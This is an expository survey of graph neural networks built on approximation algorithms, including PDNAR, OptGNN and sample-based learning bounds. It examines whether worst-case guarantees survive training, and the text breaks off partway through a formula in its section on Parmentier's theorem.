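Training may produce weights that differ from those in the proof but fit the sample graphs about as well. Suppose the trained model multiplies ln d by 0.98 instead of 1. The computed share is then too large by a factor of d^0.02. In a graph of 16 vertices, no degree exceeds 15, so the error is at most 6 percent, but at a vertex with 1,000 neighbours it is 15 percent. The prices there can add up to more than the vertex's weight, in which case they are no longer fair and no longer bound the optimum.

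Existing proofs that training finds the right weights require restrictive conditions. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks can learn local graph algorithms exactly, but the result holds in the limit of infinite width and requires training data that encode the algorithm's instructions in a special way. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) studies the easier task of extracting a graph algorithm from a large network that has already learned it. The running time of its method grows exponentially with the product of the graph size and the number of rounds, so the method is efficient only when both are fixed.

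*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the result PDNAR would need. It gives conditions under which a low enough loss on a suitable finite training set guarantees that a network approximates an algorithm on inputs of every size. Networks that take plain sums over neighbours in graphs of unbounded degree don't meet these conditions, and PDNAR takes such a sum in step 3. The paper also leaves open whether gradient descent reaches a low enough loss, and leaves approximation algorithms to future work.

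Small errors also accumulate, because each round starts from the output of the last. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how well networks memorize sequences, gives a simple identity for this. If εⱼ is the chance of an error in step j when all earlier steps were right, then

P(all K steps right) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)⋯(1 − ε_K)

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, a 20-step run has no errors 98 percent of the time, but a 500-step run only 61 percent. After the first error, the network may be in a state that no correct run would produce, so its error rate in training may no longer apply. A wrong step doesn't always make the solution worse, and adding one needless vertex increases the total weight only by that vertex's weight. But if the network leaves out the centre of a star, it may have to include all the leaves.

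Developers reduce this problem by changing the network's inputs during training. After each training round, He and Vitercik start the next one from the algorithm's true state half the time, and otherwise from the network's own prediction. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022) explains this compromise. Losses tended to grow without limit along a run when networks trained only on their own predictions and the states included real numbers such as residual weights. But feeding in true states made performance significantly worse on sorting and on Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees, since a network in use never receives them. Even looped networks that match every intermediate state in training can fail on larger graphs, as *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes.

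The second part of PDNAR's loss, the optimality loss, is meant to move the network away from the algorithm. Take a path a–b–c with vertex weights 0.4, 1 and 0.9. In the first round, the algorithm raises the dual variable of edge ab to 0.4 and that of bc to 0.5, which makes a tight. In the second, it raises bc by another 0.1, which makes b tight. The algorithm's cover is {a, b}, with weight 1.4, but b alone covers both edges with weight 1. The imitation loss rewards the network for including a, and the optimality loss penalizes it for doing so. Since the loss averages the imitation terms over K rounds, the optimal label counts K times as much as the algorithm's label for the final round. A network that learns to leave out a improves on the algorithm, but its cover no longer comes with dual variables that account for its weight.

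If the rounds end before the cover is complete, a greedy rule adds the missing elements. As written in the paper, the rule picks the element with the highest residual weight relative to its degree. On a star with k leaves of weight 1 where the network has chosen nothing, this rule would return a cover of weight k, although the centre alone is enough. The wording may be a mistake, because the usual greedy rule picks the lowest value. But even the usual rule has no constant-factor guarantee for vertex cover, because its worst-case approximation ratio grows with the logarithm of the largest degree. This step was rarely needed in practice, and the network left no edges uncovered on test graphs of 500 to 750 vertices.

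### Results on larger graphs

He and Vitercik trained PDNAR on 1,000 random graphs of 16 vertices for each problem. For vertex cover, they used Barabási–Albert graphs, which grow one vertex at a time, with each new vertex more likely to attach to vertices that already have many neighbours. Each test set contained 100 graphs, and they repeated each test with 10 random seeds. They also trained one variant on the algorithm's steps alone and another on optimal solutions alone. The table gives the mean weight of the network's solution divided by that of the algorithm's solution, so the network did better where the value is below 1.

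| Problem | Training targets | 16 nodes | 128 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | both | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Vertex cover | algorithm's steps only | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Vertex cover | optimal solutions only | 1.142 | 1.099 | 1.095 |
| Set cover | both | 0.979 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Set cover | algorithm's steps only | 1.008 | 0.992 | 0.975 |
| Set cover | optimal solutions only | 1.028 | 1.017 | 1.006 |
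| Hitting set | both | 0.989 | 0.965 | 1.027 |
| Hitting set | algorithm's steps only | 1.002 | 0.999 | 1.053 |
| Hitting set | optimal solutions only | 1.047 | 1.036 | 1.256 |

PDNAR still outperforms the algorithm on graphs 64 times larger than those in training for vertex cover and set cover (an equivalent form of hitting set), but not for hitting set. At 1,024 nodes, its hitting set solutions weigh 2.7 percent more than the algorithm's, and those of the variant trained only to imitate weigh 5.3 percent more. The imitation is therefore inexact, since an exact copy would match the algorithm's weight at every size. The decline is probably due to the number of rounds, because the hitting set version chooses one element per round and so needs more rounds for larger solutions, whereas the vertex cover algorithm needs far fewer rounds on large graphs.

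The design of the message steps also matters. When He and Vitercik replaced the minimum in PDNAR with a mean, the vertex cover ratio at 1,024 nodes rose from 0.957 to 1.126. Training on the algorithm's steps clearly helped on larger graphs, but it doesn't help in neural algorithmic reasoning in general. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), training on these steps, known as hints, mostly lowered accuracy on inputs that differed from the training data.

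He and Vitercik then tested the same vertex cover network on other families of graphs. At 1,024 vertices, its mean ratio to the algorithm was 0.961 on 3-connected planar graphs, 0.966 on tree-like "lobster" graphs, 0.993 on Erdős–Rényi graphs (where every pair of vertices is equally likely to have an edge) and 0.998 on linked stars. The Erdős–Rényi result is weak evidence of robustness, because these graphs were so dense that no cover could be far from optimal. Even at 64 vertices, an optimal cover contained 88 percent of the vertices on average. The linked stars are a harder test, since an optimal cover at 64 vertices contained only 8 percent of the vertices. The network's advantage on them shrank from 3.4 percent at 16 vertices to almost nothing at 1,024. For hitting set at 1,024 nodes, changing the set size from 5 elements to 3 or 8 gave ratios of 1.005 and 1.014.

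These figures compare the network with the algorithm, which may itself be far from the optimum. He and Vitercik also measured the ratio to the optimum on two collections of "RB" graphs, a standard source of hard vertex cover instances. PDNAR averaged 1.029 and 1.020, compared with 1.058 and 1.056 for the primal–dual algorithm. The commercial solver Gurobi averaged 1.011 and 1.019 within one second. Even on these hard graphs, the primal–dual algorithm was within about 6 percent of the optimum on average, far below its worst-case ratio of 2. Such tests show how much training improves typical covers, but they include few instances where the guarantee matters.

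PDNAR is also faster than the algorithm, producing a cover on graphs of 500 vertices in 0.02 seconds rather than 0.20. He and Vitercik gave both methods' covers to Gurobi as starting points. In the runs where Gurobi found an optimal solution within an hour, its mean solving time fell from 79.0 seconds to 72.6 with PDNAR's covers and to 76.7 with the algorithm's. At 750 vertices the means were 299 seconds without a starting cover and 293 with PDNAR's, a difference well within the variation between runs. A bad starting cover can only slow Gurobi down, because Gurobi's own search proves that the final answer is optimal. He and Vitercik also used the trained processor to help another network predict how busy airports are, a task with no approximation ratio to preserve.

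### Why 0.957 times 2 is not a bound

The algorithm's cover weighs at most twice the optimum on every graph, but the network's cover weighs 0.957 times as much as the algorithm's only on average. Multiplying the two figures therefore doesn't guarantee that the network's cover weighs at most 1.914 times the optimum. For example, if the network's cover weighs 0.937 times as much as the algorithm's on 99 graphs and 2.937 times as much on the hundredth, the mean is still 0.957. If the algorithm's cover on the hundredth graph weighs twice the optimum, the network's weighs nearly six times the optimum.

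Assuming P ≠ NP, complexity theory rules out this bound, because PDNAR runs in polynomial time and 1.914 is below 2. There must therefore be graphs on which the network does worse than 0.957 relative to the algorithm, though the argument doesn't show how much worse or whether such graphs occur in practice. The multiplication also assumes a factor of exactly 2. For the Gurobi experiment, He and Vitercik ran the faster version of the algorithm with ε = 0.1, which has a proven factor of about 2.22, so even the mistaken product would exceed 2 in that case.

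He and Vitercik do not claim such a bound. They note in a footnote that many primal–dual algorithms already have the best possible worst-case factor if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, and they describe their improvement as "beyond the worst-case". The conjecture was proved in October 2026, so this limit now depends only on P ≠ NP. It explains why the network can't have a better guarantee than the algorithm, but the trained network might have a worse one. He and Vitercik concede in an appendix that the method "may not explicitly preserve the worst-case approximation guarantees" in practice, which they consider acceptable because worst cases are often less common in real data. That is reasonable for a user with typical inputs, but the claim in the paper's list of contributions that PDNAR can "inherit performance guarantees" is true only of the weights in the proof.

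### Later networks built on approximation algorithms

The facility location network of Qian and colleagues is the closest successor from 2026. They start from an algorithm that computes a radius for each point. The radius is small where many other points lie nearby. The algorithm then opens a depot at each point with a probability proportional to the radius and to ln n, capped at 1, where n is the number of points. The algorithm's expected cost is at most a constant times ln n times the optimum. Like He and Vitercik, they prove that with some choice of weights, their network reproduces the algorithm and has its guarantee.

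Qian and colleagues train their network to lower the expected cost on the sample instances directly, which avoids the conflict between two sets of targets. They propose starting from weights that satisfy the bound and improving them by training, but the loss still does nothing to keep the weights where the proof applies. They leave open when gradient descent succeeds in minimizing this loss. They also prove that for any deterministic network of fixed depth that opens depots independently in this way, and for every large enough n, some instance has an expected cost of at least ln(n)/2 times the optimum. For n = 10,000, ln(n)/2 is about 4.6, while their trained network averaged a ratio of 1.012 on random graphs of that size in the plane.

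On road maps of four cities, their network's solutions cost 21 to 27 percent less than those of the best classical method they tried. The optimal costs are unknown because an exact solver had not finished after 24 hours. Road lengths can violate the triangle inequality, which the classical guarantee requires, so the classical algorithm has no proven approximation factor on these maps.

A network may not need to imitate an approximation algorithm to get good average results. Schutz and colleagues build a solution through a series of choices and train a network to make them, either by copying an expert or by trial and error. They report results on NP-hard problems that match or exceed those of more specialized networks. The solutions are valid by construction, which removes the need for a repair step and the risk of a bad repair rule, but they can still be far from optimal.

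Another approach keeps most of the classical algorithm and learns only one part. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026) does this for the travelling salesman problem with Christofides's algorithm, which normally starts from a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all the cities. The algorithm then adds a matching that pairs up the cities with an odd number of links, and shortens the result into a tour. In the learned version, a network proposes the spanning trees, and training lowers the cost of the final tour. When distances obey the triangle inequality, the matching costs at most half the optimal tour whatever the tree, so

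tour ≤ cost of the tree + ½·OPT

Christofides's factor of 3/2 relies on a minimum spanning tree having total weight at most OPT. A learned tree may be heavier, so the factor no longer follows, but the excess over the minimum weight is easy to compute and limits how much of the guarantee is lost.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Saddle-Point Problems*, extend the primal–dual idea to continuous optimization. Their network alternates between vertices and edges much as PDNAR does, but it trains without recorded steps or optimal solutions. The loss is the gap between the value of its primal solution and the bound from its dual solution, so lowering it improves both at once. They too prove that suitable weights exist, which here make the gap as small as desired given enough layers. They test the network on convex clustering, which standard methods already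 solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time and whose solutions need no rounding.

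## Building a semidefinite relaxation into a neural network

PDNAR can lose the factor of 2 because the proof needs dual variables on the edges that account for the cover's weight, and training does not preserve them. The proof of the Goemans–Williamson algorithm for Max-Cut is easier to carry over to a neural network. The main step of the proof applies to any set of unit vectors, including a network's output, and the guarantee shrinks in proportion to how far the vectors' objective value falls below the relaxation's optimum.

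### Unit vectors in place of signs

To write Max-Cut as a formula, give each vertex i a sign x(i), which is 1 in one of the two groups and −1 in the other. The product x(i)·x(j) is −1 if the edge ij runs between the groups and 1 if it doesn't, so the number of cut edges is

Σ ½(1 − x(i)·x(j)), summed over all edges ij

Choosing every sign by a coin toss cuts half the edges on average, which guarantees an expected ratio of ½. Goemans and Williamson raised this to about 0.878 in 1995. As Minzer (2021) explains in *Topics in Combinatorics*, their relaxation replaces each sign with a vector v(i) of length 1, and each product with an inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

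maximize F(v) = Σ ½(1 − v(i)·v(j)), subject to |v(i)| = 1 for every vertex i

Any cut gives a solution in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the relaxed optimum is at least the size of the best cut. In a triangle, for example, the best cut has 2 edges. The best vectors point 120 degrees apart, so each edge contributes ¾ and the relaxed optimum is 2.25. If the vectors may have as many dimensions as there are vertices, the relaxation is a semidefinite program, meaning that its unknowns (here the inner products) form a matrix without negative eigenvalues. Classical algorithms solve it to any accuracy in polynomial time.

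To turn the vectors into a cut, the algorithm draws a random hyperplane through the origin and puts the vertices on each side of it into one group. The hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, while their edge contributes ½(1 − cos θ) to F. Comparing the two quantities for a single edge gives

θ/π ≥ α·½(1 − cos θ) for every θ between 0 and π, with α ≈ 0.87856

The worst angle is about 134 degrees, where the edge contributes 0.845 to F but the hyperplane cuts it with probability only 0.742. Adding up the inequality over all edges gives

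expected cut = Σ θ(i,j)/π ≥ α·F(v)

If the vectors are optimal, F(v) is at least the size of the best cut, so the expected cut is at least 0.878 times the best. OpenAI's October 2026 hardness proof for Max-Cut shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher constant unless P = NP. The argument also works for weighted edges if no weight is negative.

### How the guarantee depends on the vectors

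The inequality for a single edge holds for any unit vectors, which a network can always produce by dividing each output by its length. If the objective F(v) is a fraction β of the best cut's value, the expected ratio is at least 0.878·β. Suppose a graph's best cut has 1,000 edges and a network's vectors reach an objective of 970. A random hyperplane then cuts at least 0.87856 × 970 ≈ 852 edges on average, for a ratio of 0.852. Optimal vectors would guarantee about 879 edges, so a 3 percent shortfall in the objective lowers the guarantee by 3 percent. Drawing several hyperplanes and keeping the best cut can only improve the result.

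Computing F(v) takes one pass over the edges. The fraction β is harder to find because the best cut is unknown, but any upper bound on the best cut gives a lower bound on β.

The guarantee is stronger on graphs that are almost bipartite. Minzer states that if the best cut contains a fraction 1 − ε of all edges, the expected cut contains at least about 1 − (2/π)·√ε of them when ε is small. Most of the angles must then be close to 180 degrees, where a random hyperplane is very likely to separate the two vectors. The argument also holds for vectors that are not optimal. On a bipartite graph with 1,000 edges, an objective of 970 guarantees an expected cut of about 889 edges instead of 852.

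But unit length alone doesn't make β large. If a network gives every vertex the same vector, F(v) is zero and the hyperplane cuts nothing. When β is below about 0.57, the guarantee is weaker than that of assigning each vertex to a side by coin toss. A worst-case guarantee for a network therefore requires a proof that its vectors reach a high objective value on every graph.

### Gradient steps as message passing

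Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, built a network called OptGNN around this relaxation. They started from a method of Burer and Monteiro, which uses vectors with only r dimensions and improves them by gradient steps. To increase F, each vector has to turn away from its neighbours' vectors:

v(i) ← normalize( v(i) − η·Σ v(j) over all neighbours j of i )

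Here η is the step size, and "normalize" divides a vector by its length. Each vertex's update uses only its neighbours' vectors, so a gradient step is a round of message passing. For a single edge whose two vectors are perpendicular, the objective is 0.5. One step with η = ½ widens the angle between them to about 143 degrees and raises the objective to 0.9.

OptGNN replaces the fixed step in layer t with a learned matrix M(t):

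v(i) ← normalize( M(t)·[ v(i) ; Σ v(j) ] )

The square brackets denote the vertex's own vector stacked on top of the sum of its neighbours' vectors, so M(t) has r rows and 2r columns. If M(t) keeps the top half and subtracts η times the bottom half, the layer performs exactly one gradient step. Training adjusts the matrices to raise the average of F over sample graphs, so it requires no solved instances. For Max-Cut, Yau and colleagues then draw 1,000 random hyperplanes and keep the best cut.

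### The theorem for constraint satisfaction problems

The main theorem covers all maximum constraint satisfaction problems. In such a problem, each variable takes one of q values, and each constraint has a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the values of at most k variables. The goal is to maximize the average score. Max-Cut has one constraint per edge, with a score of 1 if the edge's ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise. In Max-3-SAT, the goal is to satisfy as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible.

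In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra described a single semidefinite relaxation that gives the best possible ratio for every problem in this class if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, so the optimality of this ratio now depends only on P ≠ NP. Yau and colleagues rewrite the relaxation with one vector for each group of variables that occur together in a constraint. The vectors must satisfy consistency conditions. For instance, the inner product of two variables' vectors must equal the inner product of the pair's vector with a fixed vector that represents the number 1. Squared penalties in the objective enforce these conditions. Each vector's gradient involves only vectors whose variables share a constraint with its own, so gradient descent is again message passing.

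Let Φ be the number of constraints times q^k. By the theorem, about Φ⁴/ε⁴ rounds are enough to satisfy the conditions to within ε and come within ε of the relaxed optimum. Small random perturbations keep the descent from stalling at a saddle point, and with enough dimensions, every point where it can settle is nearly optimal. Therefore, for some setting of its matrices, an OptGNN with about Φ⁴/ε⁴ layers and vectors of dimension Φ reaches the same accuracy.

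Like the theorem for PDNAR, this one shows what the networks can represent, although the paper's abstract says that they "can learn" these algorithms. A separate lemma, discussed in the next section, bounds how many sample instances training needs.

The vectors must still be rounded to an assignment. For general constraint satisfaction problems, the proof uses a rounding method by Raghavendra and Steurer whose running time is doubly exponential in a polynomial of kq/ε. This time is constant for fixed k, q and ε, but far too long in practice. Max-Cut does not need this method because rounding with a random hyperplane already achieves the best ratio.

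### Where the deployed network leaves the theorem

The networks in the experiments have far fewer layers than the theorem calls for. One test set has Barabási–Albert graphs with up to 500 vertices and 1,984 edges, so Φ is about 8,000 for the largest. Even for ε = 0.1, an error that could amount to a fifth of the best cut's value, Φ⁴/ε⁴ is about 4 × 10¹⁹ layers if the hidden constant is 1. The Max-Cut networks had 8 or 16 layers. The theorem gives only a sufficient depth, and far fewer layers might be enough, but its guarantee doesn't cover networks this shallow. The sufficient depth also grows with the instance, whereas a trained network has a fixed number of layers.

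The vectors also have fewer dimensions, between 4 and 32 for Max-Cut instead of Φ. With one dimension, the vectors are signs, so optimizing F is the same as solving Max-Cut. Yau and colleagues say that the objective for low-dimensional vectors "is NP-hard to optimize" and that training OptGNN is then like training any other graph neural network on such problems.

Two older results show how much the dimension matters. According to *A Grothendieck-type inequality for local maxima* (2016), Burer and Monteiro proved that with at least √(2n) dimensions for n vertices, and under suitable conditions, F has no local maxima except the global one. For 500 vertices this threshold is about 32, the largest dimension that Yau and colleagues tried for Max-Cut. For lower dimensions, *Solving SDPs for synchronization and MaxCut problems via the Grothendieck inequality* (2017) proves that any local maximum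 in r ≥ 3 dimensions leads to a cut with a ratio of at least

0.878·(1 − 1/(r − 1))

This is about 0.85 for r = 32 but only 0.59 for r = 4. Neither result applies directly to OptGNN, because its final vectors need not be at a local maximum. Whatever the network's weights, a user could restore the second guarantee by continuing with ordinary gradient steps from its vectors until they reach a local maximum. A slightly weaker version of this guarantee, with a ratio of 0.82 for r = 32, allows the steps to stop at an approximate local maximum.

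Training may also move the matrices away from those in the proof. The paper's pseudocode for Max-Cut adds each vertex's vector to the sum of its neighbours' vectors before applying a single matrix, so no matrix can keep the vector and subtract the sum, as a gradient step requires. If the experiments used this version, the trained networks could not have reproduced the algorithm layer by layer, whatever their weights.

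OptGNN rounds with random hyperplanes on Max-Cut, so the edge-by-edge inequality still holds for the deployed network. Its expected cut on any graph is at least 0.878 times the objective value its vectors reach on that graph. But no one has proved a lower bound on that value for the trained network. Yau and colleagues conclude that OptGNN combines approximation guarantees with the ability to adapt to data, but the weights for which they prove the guarantee are not the trained weights they use to measure adaptation.

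### Results on Max-Cut and vertex cover

Yau and colleagues compared OptGNN's cuts with the best that Gurobi found in eight seconds. The mean ratio was between 0.989 and 1.000 on each of 20 sets of random and real graphs. However, the published values for OptGNN and Gurobi cannot be plain cut sizes. On the Barabási–Albert graphs with 400 to 500 vertices, OptGNN averages 2,198 and Gurobi 2,212, although none of these graphs has more than 1,984 edges. The value of 1,255 for a greedy algorithm is plausible.

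Adding half the number of edges to each cut's size would explain the excess. If that is what happened, the true averages are about 1,306 for OptGNN and 1,320 for Gurobi. OptGNN would then beat the greedy algorithm by about 4 percent, rather than the 75 percent the published figures imply, and fall short of Gurobi by about 1.1 percent rather than 0.7 percent. OptGNN took 0.07 seconds on these graphs, and Gurobi was already ahead after 0.1 seconds.

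On GSET, a standard collection of Max-Cut instances, OptGNN came closer to the best known cuts than the greedy algorithm and two semidefinite methods, including Goemans–Williamson, did. It did not beat ANYCSP, a neural network that searches by repeatedly revising an assignment.

OptGNN also solves vertex cover, using a penalty for uncovered edges. The theorem does not extend to this problem, because a cover must satisfy every constraint rather than as many as possible. On the same Barabási–Albert graphs, its covers contained 248.7 vertices on average, compared with 246.5 for Gurobi after eight seconds and 302.5 for a greedy algorithm. On every dataset, its covers were on average at most 3.1 percent larger than Gurobi's.

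The design of the layers contributed to these results. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 400 to 500 vertices, OptGNN's covers averaged 421 vertices, while four other graph neural networks trained with the same loss averaged between 441 and 444, and the greedy algorithm averaged 443. The differences were often minor on small real graphs, and one of the other networks did slightly better than OptGNN on a set of protein graphs.

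### Max-3-SAT and the value of a proof

For Max-3-SAT, Yau and colleagues tested on random formulas with 100 variables, drawn the same way as the training formulas. The table gives results for formulas with 400 clauses, or 4 per variable.

| Solver | Mean unsatisfied clauses | Seconds per formula |
|---|---|---|
| WalkSAT, 100 restarts | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| WalkSAT, 1 restart | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Survey propagation | 3.32 | 0.001 |
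| OptGNN | 4.46 | 0.01 |
| ErdősGNN | 5.46 | 0.01 |
| Gradient descent on OptGNN's type of loss | 6.85 | 6.80 |
| Low-rank semidefinite solver | 12.38 | 0.66 |

WalkSAT is a local search that repeatedly changes the value of a variable in an unsatisfied clause. Survey propagation is a message-passing method from statistical physics, and ErdősGNN is an earlier neural network that outputs a probability for each variable. The solvers ranked in the same order with 430 clauses, where WalkSAT with 100 restarts left 0.68 clauses unsatisfied, OptGNN left 5.84, and the low-rank solver left 14.27.

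The low-rank solver is closest to the methods behind the proofs, but it does worst. Part of the reason may be that a relaxation's objective doesn't determine how well its vectors round. In Max-Cut, for example, suppose that all 1,000 edges of a graph have the worst angle, 134 degrees. The objective is about 845, but a hyperplane cuts only 742 edges on average. If instead 845 edges had an angle of 180 degrees and the rest an angle of zero, the objective would be the same, but every hyperplane would cut 845 edges. A solver that reaches the relaxed optimum can therefore return a worse solution than one whose vectors have a lower objective but lie closer to a single line.

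The learned matrices also help. Ordinary gradient descent on the same type of loss took 1,000 steps and used ten times as many hyperplanes as OptGNN, but still left more clauses unsatisfied. Even so, one run of WalkSAT took about as long as OptGNN and left roughly a fifth as many clauses unsatisfied. Yau and colleagues suggest that adding a local search would improve OptGNN's solutions, but did not test this.

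For Max-3-SAT, the best possible guarantee is too weak to distinguish these solvers. Random values satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average, and Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher constant fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. On a satisfiable formula with 400 clauses, an optimal guarantee allows 50 unsatisfied clauses, four times as many as the low-rank solver left. A user with formulas like these would choose WalkSAT for its average results, but averages do not bound how many clauses WalkSAT or OptGNN could leave unsatisfied on other formulas.

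### Networks that solve the relaxation itself

More recently, Qian and Morris (2026) studied whether a network can recover the optimal solution of a semidefinite program, rather than just good vectors for rounding. In *On the Expressive Power of GNNs to Solve Linear SDPs*, they prove that the usual design cannot. This design has a node for each entry of the unknown matrix and a node for each constraint, and it passes messages between them.

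Max-Cut on a path a–b–c–d shows the problem. The optimal solution puts a and c on the same side and a and d on opposite sides, so the matrix entries for these pairs are 1 and −1. Neither pair is an edge, and the constraints involve only the diagonal of the matrix. The network therefore gives both entries the same starting numbers, and no message distinguishes them, so it must output the same value for both.

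Qian and Morris show that a larger network avoids this failure. It stores numbers for every pair of vertices and updates the pair (i, j) by combining the pairs (i, u) and (u, j) for every third vertex u. They prove that this network can imitate the steps of a standard solver. On test problems, starting that solver from the network's predictions made it up to 80 percent faster. Their impossibility result does not contradict the theorem for OptGNN, because OptGNN's random starting vectors already distinguish the vertices.

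In the larger design, the computation per layer grows with the cube of the number of vertices. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks*, present a version for Max-Cut that needs less computation on sparse graphs. It outputs unit vectors for rounding and a number for each vertex, from which they calculate an upper bound on the value of every cut. The raw numbers may not give a valid bound, so they raise all of them by the same amount, just enough to make it valid. This correction works for any network weights, so poor training can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. On random test graphs, the network's predicted objective differed from the relaxed optimum by 0.1 to 0.6 percent on average.

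Chen and colleagues use the network inside branch and bound, an exact search that discards a group of cuts once an upper bound shows none of them can beat the best cut found so far. The search still returns an optimal cut, so the ratio is 1, but its running time can grow exponentially. On benchmark graphs with 100 vertices and half of all possible edges, the mean solving time fell from more than 11 hours with the commercial solver Mosek to 75 minutes with the network. The search examined 17 percent more subproblems because the network's bounds were looser, but each one took much less time. Evaluating many subproblems at once contributed to the speedup.

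The largest speed-up was 10.6-fold, on graphs with positive and negative edge weights. Rounding alone would not guarantee a ratio of 0.878 on such graphs, because multiplying the edge-by-edge inequality by a negative weight reverses it. The exact search does not depend on that guarantee. However, the network's search does not consistently beat the best classical exact solvers, such as BiqCrunch, which tighten the relaxation with extra constraints.

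## What training on sample instances can promise

For both PDNAR and OptGNN, some setting of the weights has a proven guarantee, but the proofs don't show that training finds it. Learning theory shows that, with enough sample instances, a well-trained solver is nearly as good on average as the best setting of its weights. So if any setting has a guarantee, the trained solver nearly meets that guarantee on average. It can still do very badly on individual instances.

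### Choosing an algorithm from samples

In *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) treated choosing an algorithm as a statistical learning problem. Their model has a class of algorithms, such as all settings of a network's weights, and an unknown distribution D over instances. On each instance, each algorithm has a cost between 0 and some maximum H, such as its running time or the value of its solution. The learner receives m independent samples from D and picks the algorithm with the lowest average cost on them. The aim is for that algorithm to also have a low expected cost on new instances from D.

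The danger is overfitting. If the class is flexible enough, as the survey *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) points out, some setting may simply memorize solutions to the training instances. Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the pseudo-dimension d. It is the largest number of instances that one can choose, with a cost threshold for each, so that every pattern of "above" and "below" the thresholds occurs for some algorithm in the class. For a class of K algorithms, d is at most log₂ K. If

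m ≥ c·(H/ε)²·(d + ln(1/δ))

for a suitable constant c, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, every algorithm's average cost on the samples is within ε of its expected cost.

Some infinite classes also have a small pseudo-dimension. One example is a family of greedy rules for the knapsack problem, where the task is to pack items of the greatest total value into a limited space. Each rule packs items in decreasing order of v/s^ρ, where v is an item's value, s its size and ρ a parameter to tune. Almost equal values of ρ can produce completely different packings, but any two items swap places in the order at no more than one value of ρ. A finite set of instances therefore divides the range of ρ into finitely many intervals, and all values of ρ within an interval give the same packing for each instance. By counting the intervals, Gupta and Roughgarden show that d grows only with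 the logarithm of the number of items. A developer can also find the best ρ for the samples by trying one value from each interval.

*How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2019) extended this reasoning to any algorithm whose performance is a piecewise well-behaved function of its parameters, such as a piecewise constant or piecewise linear one. The bound holds however the developer chose the parameters, including by hand.

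### The average version of a guarantee

Suppose that with weights w*, a solver for a minimization problem never exceeds α times the optimum, and let ŵ be the trained weights. Write C(w) for the expected cost over D and Ĉ(w) for the average cost on the training instances. If every Ĉ(w) is within ε of C(w), then

C(ŵ) ≤ Ĉ(ŵ) + ε ≤ Ĉ(w*) + ε ≤ C(w*) + 2ε ≤ α·E[OPT] + 2ε

The second step holds because the trained weights give the lowest average objective value on the samples. The last step averages the worst-case guarantee over D. The trained solver's expected objective value is therefore at most α times the expected optimum, plus an error that shrinks as the training set grows.

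This argument doesn't require training to find the best weights. Its second step only requires the trained solver to do at least as well as w* on the training instances, which a developer can check by running the classical algorithm on them. The average version doesn't even require weights that reproduce the classical algorithm. Balcan and colleagues note that adding the best worst-case algorithm to the class doesn't increase their sample bound, however different that algorithm is from the rest. If the developer then picks either the trained solver or the classical algorithm, whichever does better on the samples, the choice is at most slightly worse than the classical algorithm on average. A representation theorem therefore adds little to an average guarantee.

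A bound on expected cost also differs from a bound on the mean ratio, because instances with large optima dominate the expected cost. Suppose two instances are equally likely, with optima of 10 and 1,000, and a solver returns solutions costing 100 and 1,000. Its expected cost is only 1.09 times the expected optimum, but its ratios are 10 and 1, with a mean of 5.5. Using the ratio as the cost would fix this, but the developer would then have to know or estimate the optimum of every training instance.

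The required number of samples grows with the square of H, so the theorem needs a limit on how bad the solver can be. For a choice among 1,000 settings whose ratios always lie between 1 and 10, about 172,000 instances are enough for ε = 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value. If ratios could reach 100, the same bound would give a figure 121 times as large. A vertex cover solver that might return all the leaves of a star has no limit H that holds for graphs of every size.

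### Parmentier's theorem

*Learning structured approximations of combinatorial optimization problems* (Parmentier, 2025) claims that if a network can encode an approximation algorithm, the learned solver "will retain the approximation ratio guarantee". The theorem behind this claim bounds an average over instances, and the body of the paper does say "in expectation".

The main example is a two-stage spanning tree problem, in which a planner has to connect all the vertices of a graph by a tree. Each edge has one value if the planner buys it now and another if they buy it later, and the later value depends on which of several scenarios occurs. The planner wants to maximize the expected total value. The learned part of the solver gives each edge one "now" value and a single "later" value, both weighted sums of the edge's features. A standard algorithm then finds the best tree for these values.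 The planner buys the edges marked "now" and completes the tree optimally once the scenario is known. The solver compares this plan with buying nothing now and returns the better one.

If each "later" value is the edge's average over the scenarios and each "now" value is the true one, this is a known approximation algorithm with a ratio of ½. Let F be the value the optimal plan gets from edges bought now, and S its expected value from edges bought later. Buying nothing now gets at least S, and the other plan gets at least F, so the better of the two gets at least (F + S)/2.

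With other weights, buying nothing now still gets at least S, but the other plan may get less than F. Suppose edges have value only if the planner buys them now, and the learned weights mark every edge "later". Both plans are then worth nothing, so the ratio is 0. The design therefore doesn't guarantee ½ for all weights, so any guarantee has to come from training.

For n training instances, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

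average gap ≤ 24√π·M·d/(σ√n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + a + P·σ

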